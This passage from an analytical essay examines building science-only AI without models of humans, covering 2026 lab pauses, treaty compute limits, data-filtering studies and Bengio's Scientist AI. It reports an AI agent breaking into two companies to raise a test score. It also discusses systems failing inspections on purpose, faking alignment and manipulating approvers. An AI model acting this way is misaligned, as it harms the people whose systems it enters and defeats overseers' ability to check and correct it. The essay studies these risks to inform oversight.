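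The executive gave the reason that the race model predicts. The same reason applies whenever a pledge would hold a company back, since a company needs a pledge to pause only when somebody else is willing to go on. People who had followed such policies disagreed about whether the policies had ever been unconditional. Earlier arguments for them referred to escape clauses but also contained promises to delay "if needed", with no condition that rivals delay too.

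Other companies had stated in writing that their safeguards could depend on what rivals did. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not add much to the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

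Conditional promises help start an agreement, because each company can offer to hold back if the others do, but they are fragile afterwards. Suppose four companies each hold back only if the other three do, and each has a 10 per cent chance per year of dropping out for reasons of its own. The arrangement has a 66 per cent chance of surviving the first year (0.9⁴) and a 12 per cent chance of surviving five years.

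### The pauses of 2026

Companies briefly paused model training in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also paused training after incidents involving its agents. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the pauses to a letter calling for a slower pace, which both companies had endorsed within hours of its publication. One commentator hoped that next time the companies would pause before losing control.

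OpenAI came closer to this in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI gave up a finished product, although it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, having already moved dozens. Its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, which suggests that investors do not always punish caution, though rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough had also been circulating that weekend.

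Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the chief executive had made a false public statement, a whistleblower would probably come forward, which was the best check outsiders had.

These events show that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay of weeks or months. They are weaker evidence that a company would follow the two-step proposal, because a delayed assistant can still be sold afterwards, while a company that leaves out human models gives up the assistant for the whole restricted phase.

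Anthropic's proposals give a rough measure of how much more restraint a company will accept if its rivals are bound too. Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will, on its own, try a 14-day version.

### Whether an example can spread

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He thinks a careful company at the frontier can do more good through a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

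Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, liked this effect but thought Anthropic's standards were still far too low (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, 2026). A company that stays in front to set an example also speeds up its rivals' progress towards superintelligence. He pointed out that the company could set the example from second place, and Amodei accepts that this would work to some extent.

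Competition for researchers can plausibly spread a practice that is easy to adopt, such as letting outside evaluators work inside the company. It is much less likely to spread a restriction that removes a company's main product. A rival that lost a few researchers over its use of human models could use the money its assistant earned to hire replacements.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with some illustrative odds. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well with Anthropic in the race and 60 per cent if it leaves the race to others, stopping alone is a bad bet. But stopping might persuade the others to stop too. Suppose that a general halt had a 95 per cent chance of ending well, and that *q* is the chance that the others would follow. Stopping is then better if

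0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8,

which requires *q* to be more than 57 per cent. A company that reached this conclusion would do better to ask its rivals first, and in the United States that may be illegal.

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A pact to leave out human models would be harder to defend than talks about safety tests, because its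 purpose would be to keep a popular product from improving. A law requiring every company to leave them out would avoid the problem.

### Exemptions from a ban

A national law binds companies in only one country. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's proposed treaty, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Shah's first situation therefore requires something close to a worldwide agreement. That agreement's exemptions would determine whether anyone could legally build the science system that the two-step proposal needs.

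In 2023, while calling for a worldwide end to large training runs, Yudkowsky said he might exempt AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, provided training stopped before they began to talk or plan. He would drop the idea at once if it complicated the ban. One reader objected that the exemption would make enforcement far harder and allow dangerous ability to build up in a single field. Excluding internet text would keep most models of humans out of these systems. The limit on planning goes further, and might exclude a system able to organise a year of experiments on brain tissue.

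MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* develops a similar idea in more detail. It considers a single international project, with all other frontier development banned. MIRI would rather shut the project down, but if it had to run one, it would have a weak AI rewrite the facts from medical papers in a special-purpose language, then train a second AI on the rewritten facts. Suppose a paper reports that a drug shrank tumours in 14 of 20 mice, to the authors' surprise and contrary to a rival group's claims. The second AI would learn the drug, the dose and the result, but nothing about the surprise or the rivalry.

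MIRI also guessed which subjects would make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would. Its list includes computer programming, computer science, AI research, human psychology, predicting individual people, game theory and decision theory. Only two of these seven are specifically about people, so an AI without human models could still know most of the subjects that worry MIRI. Some candidates for a decisive task also require subjects on the list. Writing secure software requires programming, and designing tamper-proof chips would require a good deal of computer science.

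Even a purely medical AI would eventually learn about the wider world. MIRI describes medical facts as shadows cast by that world, from which a sufficiently capable system would start to infer the rest. The project would therefore have to halt at the first warning sign, of the kind Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus showed in 2024, instead of training the AI to stop showing it. MIRI would trust ten people at most to do this, and it did not think governments should take its word for who they were. That is a good reason to look for a rule that inspectors could apply without knowing whom to trust.

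### Limits on computation and on generality

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues uses such a rule. It limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, because nobody can confidently predict an AI's abilities before it is trained. Developers may train freely below 10²² operations, need approval between 10²² and 10²⁴, and may not train above 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about three times that upper limit.

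Narrow systems get several exemptions. The draft encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery and materials science, as long as it does not advance general abilities. A technical body can also permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. AlphaFold would not have needed an exemption. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) estimates that training it took a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a common outside estimate, AlphaFold took about 2 × 10²⁰, a fiftieth of the level at which approval begins.

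A system strong enough for a decisive task would probably need much more, so either veto could block it. It would also be barred from some work, because the draft restricts research on more efficient AI chips. That would cover AlphaChip's work on Google's TPUs and the cheaper chips that worried Hubinger.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, considers AI systems most dangerous when they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes making developers of such systems liable for harm even if they were not careless, and requiring government approval before training. Systems that are weak, narrow or passive could qualify for ordinary liability instead. No system, whatever its properties, could exceed 10²⁷ operations in training, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft, or 10²⁰ operations per second in use.

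Aguirre's examples show how little this depends on human models. He classes AlphaFold as intelligent but not general, and GPT-4 as general but not highly intelligent, so each has one of the three properties and falls in the same tier. MuZero, which learned games without being told the rules, has two properties and would face stricter requirements than GPT-4, even though it has almost no information about people. Aguirre also warns that greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others, which is close to Shah's fear that a very strong science system would learn about people on its own.

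| Proposal | What decides whether developers may build a system | A narrow biology system | A stronger chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's exception | Subject, data and level of ability | Allowed until it talks or plans | Banned |
| MIRI's note | Subject and data | Allowed in one project, until the first warning sign | Banned |
| Scher and colleagues | Computation, with exemptions by use | Allowed, with approval for larger runs | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |
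| Aguirre | Autonomy, generality and intelligence, under a cap | Allowed, perhaps with a safety case | Allowed below the cap, with stricter rules as it gains properties |

MIRI's treaty draft would come closest to producing the restricted phase, although it never explicitly mentions human models. Existing assistants could keep running and narrow science could continue, but nobody could train much stronger assistants. However, the assistants of December 2026 are far more capable than those of 2025, when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. Scher and colleagues had already warned that monitoring would become harder if AI systems became able to do AI research while running, without new training.

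### Whether an inspector could tell

Counting the operations in a training run is much easier than certifying that the resulting system knows nothing about people. Inspectors could start with the training code and data. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a run above 10²² operations must disclose all of both, and inspectors from the United States and China must be present and give written approval. Aguirre describes chips that could produce cryptographic proof of which code and data went into a model, so that a developer could not show inspectors one dataset and train on another. Inspectors could also tell from the code whether the developer was using people's ratings as a reward.

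Inspectors would then have to search the data for information about people. Suppose a developer declares 300 billion tokens of scientific data, as much text as AlphaProof started with, but one document in every thousand is ordinary human writing. If the documents are equally long, the hidden writing comes to 300 million tokens, or about 3,000 books. Inspectors who read 3,000 documents at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the hidden ones (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If only one document in a million is hidden writing, they will almost certainly miss it, but the AI will have learned from only about three books of it.

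Sampling can therefore catch crude cheating. It works less well for scientific papers, which are also written to persuade. MIRI's translation step would help if someone also inspected the translator. Formal code written by a language model would be even harder to check, because a reader may not recognise what its style reveals about people.

Tests of the finished system can show that it has a model of humans but cannot prove that it lacks one. Correctly predicting which of two diagrams a reviewer will prefer would reveal such a model, but a failure may only mean that the inspectors posed the question in a form the system can't process. A very capable system might also fail on purpose, though it would need some model of the inspectors to have a reason to.

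Even a correct certificate could go out of date within a day. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training a system with 100 billion parameters on another billion tokens of conversation, the equivalent of 10,000 books, would take 6 × 10²⁰ operations, about a seventeenth of the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval. At the speed the draft assumes, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most that anyone may keep outside a monitored facility, could do it in about ten hours. The owners could also give the system psychology textbooks to read while it worked, which would involve no training.

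A treaty that protected the restriction would therefore have to control copies and use as well as training. It could require the science system to stay in a monitored facility and to learn from and work with only listed kinds of data, such as measurements, molecular structures and formal proofs. Such a list is cruder than a ban on human models, but two governments that distrust each other could check compliance with it. They would have to keep checking for the whole restricted phase, and either could refuse to approve a system that it expected to help the other more.

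## Adding human models after the restricted phase

The two-step proposal ends with an AI that understands people, so developers eventually have to give the system the data they withheld. The sixth assumption is that they can do this safely. Nobody has tried, because nobody has built a powerful system without human models. The nearest experiments leave one dangerous subject out of a language model's training and then measure how hard it is to teach the model that subject afterward.

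### Leaving out one subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to make language models that anyone could download and modify but that would be of little help in making a biological weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For the filtered models, a program searched every document for terms taken from 24,453 papers on risky biology. The strictest filter removed any document containing at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the total. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

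The filtered models did no better than guessing on questions about the missing biology when they had to judge each answer separately. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not decline. The researchers then trained the models on 305 million tokens of the missing material, in 10,000 steps, to try to restore the knowledge. Scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after a model has learned a subject usually fail within a few hundred steps.

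The filter did not help when the information was in the prompt. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only after reading the summary of a particular paper, and the filtered models did well when given the summary. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful subjects, prevented this, but nothing the researchers tried worked when a model was both retrained and given the information in its prompt.

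Casper told the University of Oxford that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". A year later, his co-author O'Brien (2026) wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering alone is not enough and that the paper may have been too optimistic. In 2025 O'Brien had thought that an attacker who already had the right papers would gain little from a model that could read them. By autumn 2026 AI agents were running his own experiments day and night, and they helped him enormously even though he already knew how to code. A more capable system can do more with the information it is given.

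### Stronger filters, and a filter for text about AI

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and parts of words from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed, the matching unfiltered model needed about one thirtieth of the computation. Both methods worked better on larger models.

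Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered out medicine, but they interrupted the training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. During the restricted phase, this resistance would hinder a thief who wanted to add human models to a stolen system. At the end of the phase, it would also hinder the developers, so a developer who intends to teach a subject later should probably use filtering alone.

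*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing text about AI itself. The study trained models of the same size as O'Brien's and asked them what an AI assistant would do in thousands of invented situations. Each question offered two actions, one of which would help the AI preserve itself, gain power or reach some other improper end. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines, reduced this to 31 per cent. Another model was trained on all the ordinary text plus about five billion tokens of invented documents in which AIs behave well under pressure. It chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time.

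In this test, good examples improved the models' choices more than ignorance did, and they also worked when they came late. After the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, models that had seen such examples throughout training chose badly 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for models that had seen them only in the last 1 per cent of basic training. But choosing the right one of two answers is easy compared with behaving well. These models had also been reading about people all along, so they already had models of humans to help them understand what they were newly learning about AI.

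### Why people are harder to leave out than viruses

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but badly for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. Human models include both. A finding about how often reviewers overlook errors in footnotes may appear in a few dozen papers, and a filter could catch most of them. A sense of when a reader will lose patience could come from almost any page of prose, so removing everything that might teach it would leave little except code, formulas and measurements.

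Even small amounts of information about people in the training data can matter. Rathi and Radford note that the language model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. An AI built for science might learn about people in the same way from the acknowledgements in physics papers.

Knowledge of humans is also easier to put back than knowledge of dangerous biology. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the dangerous biology did not return. But ordinary text is itself a source of knowledge about humans, so the same training would supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that an attacker would struggle to find good data, since the collection of papers and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, whereas novels and other text about people are easy to find.

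The comparison favours the proposal in one respect. A commenter on O'Brien's work pointed out that a model trained without any text about bombs might still work out how to build one if it knew enough physics and chemistry, and that developers could not prevent this without making it worse at other problems. A science system cannot work out from chemistry which diagrams a reviewer likes, so it would need some evidence about people first, though Shah feared that a very strong system would seek it out.

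### Teaching the existing system about people

The simplest route is to train the finished science system on human text. Its developers would keep everything it had already learned, and the results from late training suggest that lessons taught late can have a lasting effect.

But the change could happen very fast. The attempt to restore the missing biology took 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, whereas Tice and colleagues put a full training run for a model of this size at about 20,000 chip-hours. If the developers divided a similar course of human text into 100 lessons and tested the system after each, it would train for about ten minutes between tests. A far more capable system would probably learn more from each lesson. At some point it would become able to predict its testers, and a good result would then be weaker evidence. The developers might not notice, because the scores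 could keep improving.

Partway through this teaching, a system might also learn what reassures people before it learns what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant advised developers to model humans very well or not at all, but a system taught gradually will model them imperfectly for a time. Developers could try to teach the system about people's wishes first and leave out how people check its work, but most text mixes the two. For example, a doctor's account of what a patient wanted may also show how the doctor changed the patient's mind.

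The system would also keep any goals it had developed during the restricted phase. Years of work on technical problems might have given it a goal of its own, such as acquiring more computing power. Before the change, it would know too little about its operators to hide this goal well. Afterwards, it may have read that developers retrain AIs that reveal such goals. Tice and colleagues discuss the danger of a model that pretends to be aligned so that training will not change its preferences. They suggest giving a model good tendencies before behavioural training begins, but a science system would have had no opportunity to acquire them.

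Developers could reduce these risks by using a sealed facility to teach a copy of the system about people, starting with examples of AIs behaving well, and withholding descriptions of how people monitor AI. They should also keep the original, because nobody can reliably make a system forget what it has learned about people. The only dependable way to undo the teaching is to delete the copy and return to the original.

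### Training a second system

Alternatively, developers could leave the science system alone and train another one on human text from the start. They would have more experience to guide them, since they already make chat assistants this way. The second system would acquire language, technical skill and knowledge of people together, so it would not already be very capable when it was first trained on human data. The original would remain useful for technical jobs that need an independent audit. It could also check some of the second system's work, for instance by proving that a program cannot send data outside the building.

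The danger comes when developers connect the science system to one that models humans. In the open-book test, the model combined its skill with knowledge from the page to produce answers that the filter was supposed to prevent. If the second system had bad goals, it could divide a harmful project into technical questions and put them to the science system separately. The science system would then have little chance of detecting their purpose.

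O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a database that its model can consult only when working for trusted users. The operators could likewise let the second system consult the first only on approved subjects. But people would have to approve the requests, and the second system would know how to word them to get approval.

The second system's strength also matters a great deal. If it is much weaker than the first, the proposal already permits it during the restricted phase, and training it does not complete the second step. If it is equally strong, its developers have to solve value alignment for a powerful AI, with only the research from the restricted phase to make this easier than it was at the start.

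### Passing through a predictor without goals

A third approach lets the AI model people but tries to keep it from having goals of its own. LawZero, a nonprofit led by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is developing such a design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it "Scientist AI". It would predict what people and other agents do, including when they lie. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would work.

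1. Software sorts the training data into established facts, such as measurements and proofs, and records of who said what. "Red is the best colour" becomes the fact that a certain person wrote those words.
2. The predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true. When someone has made a claim, it has to consider whether the claim is true as one possible explanation of why they made it. This is supposed to teach it to explain what people write instead of imitating them.
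3. Training rewards only agreement with the fixed data. It never takes account of what happens after somebody reads a prediction.
4. Before releasing an answer, a separate program asks the predictor how much the release would raise the chance of certain harms. If the increase is too large, the user gets no answer.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the third step with a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup. If he wants to be right about the result, he can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. The predictor's training gives it no reason to do anything similar, because the data it has to match are already fixed.

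This addresses the audit problem differently. The predictor might be able to predict which diagrams a reviewer likes, but its training would not have rewarded it for using them. Developers could undo this by trying ten versions and keeping the one whose answers had the effects they liked best. That would select for influence again, and Bengio and colleagues forbid it. Their design does less to prevent mindcrime, since the predictor may still model people in great detail.

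Bengio and colleagues also give a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any one level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument for a tiny R is that a serious plot would need many wrong answers that all fit together, and the argument for a small C is that training never rewards the results of such a plot. Nobody has measured either number in a working system. The sorting software in the first step still exists only as a list of requirements. The result does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of any agent built around the predictor. *Some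 Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a sceptical essay, expects the design to run into the same kind of alignment failures as AI agents.

A working predictor could help align its successor, which Hubinger's STEM AI could not do, and this would fill a large gap in the two-step proposal. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how.

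The risky step would then be turning the predictor into an agent, which Bengio and colleagues note would happen if the system's own outputs and new observations were fed into its next query. An owner could easily do that without retraining the system. LawZero says the predictor can predict when an action will violate a moral principle but "does not itself care" about such principles. It would supply knowledge of human values, but developers would still have to solve value alignment. If they could build such a predictor from human text now, they would have much less reason to begin with a system that knows nothing about people.

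### Whether language models have ended part of the wait

Researchers were supposed to use the delay partly to work out how to put human values into a form a machine can use. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had already done much of this. He separated three problems: getting an AI to understand what people value, getting a usable statement of those values out of it, and getting it to act on them.

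Barnett accepted that MIRI had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand people. But he thought MIRI had expected the second problem to be hard as well. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a genie grants a wish to get your mother out of a burning building by throwing her out of it. GPT-4 would not make that mistake. It gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. Barnett did not argue that GPT-4 cared about human values, but it would tell anyone who asked about them, whereas an AI that merely understood them might lie or stay silent. He expected later models to judge outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person, so that people could use those judgements as a statement of human values.

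Yudkowsky replied that the third problem had always been the central one. Human values are complicated, which makes them harder to get into an AI's preferences, however well the AI can predict them. He compared the progress to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Another critic remarked that "ask GPT-4 what is good" is a short instruction, but so is "ring a random number and ask whoever answers". Others pointed out that this comparison is a little unfair, because a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could read everything the AI had read.

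A stronger objection is that as an AI learns more about the world, every goal becomes easier to express in concepts it already has. This applies to what people want, but also to "obtain more computers" and "appear helpful until nobody is watching". Better understanding makes training more likely to produce a good outcome only if it favors good goals over bad ones, and nobody has shown that it does.

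Barnett seems right about the second problem in ordinary cases, and the models of 2026 are stronger evidence for his view than GPT-4 was. But his standard is ordinary human judgement, which may differ from what people would want on reflection and may fail when a far more capable system searches for plans that win approval. As for the third problem, an AI agent broke into two companies in July 2026 to raise its test score, even though models of its generation can readily explain why people should not do that.

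The wait is therefore shorter than it looked, but perhaps not by much. Suppose researchers had expected to need 20 years, including five for stating human values, and no longer need those five. If dangerous AI is five years away, the remaining research would still have to speed up three times as much as the approach of dangerous AI, rather than four times.

### Criteria for ending the phase

MIRI's plan had no test for when its stable period should end. The table lists five conditions that people could set for the restricted phase.

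| Condition | Possible evidence | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| The statement of human values is good enough | A powerful search finds very few plans that the statement allows and people reject after careful thought | Outside researchers, with panels of the public |
| Inspectors can detect hidden goals | They find goals that another team has planted in test models | Inspectors with no stake in the project |
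| The effects of adding human models are predictable | Developers correctly forecast the results of rehearsals on systems of several sizes | Developers make the forecasts and inspectors check them |
| The developers can undo the change | In a drill, they shut down the new system and go back to the old one | Security specialists from outside the company |
| People accept the purpose of the new system | An open decision, after a public debate | Governments, ideally several together |

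The second condition is the easiest to quantify. If inspectors find the planted goal in all 59 test models, they can be 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than one in 20 planted goals (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). Goals that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones, so this test would be a minimum requirement. Answers to a questionnaire like the one Tice and colleagues used would be poor evidence here, because a model with bad goals could choose every good answer.

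Rathi and Radford found that the effects of filtering change with scale, so rehearsals would have to cover systems of different sizes. Researchers could run them on weaker systems during the restricted phase, but even the last rehearsal would involve a less capable system than the real one. Accurate forecasts at every size so far would be a reason to make a small further increase in size, but not a very large one.

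Those closest to the project are badly placed to judge when the restricted phase should end. A company that wants to sell assistants would gain from ending it too soon, while operators who control all superhuman engineering would lose power when it ended. The conditions and pass marks should therefore be public before the phase begins, when nobody yet knows whom they will inconvenience. The rules should also cover the possibility that the answer to Bengio's first question is no, and nobody can make a superintelligent agent safe. In that case, the right decision is to keep the technical system and never take the second step. Because that conclusion would also suit operators who simply wanted to stay in charge, somebody else should have to confirm it.
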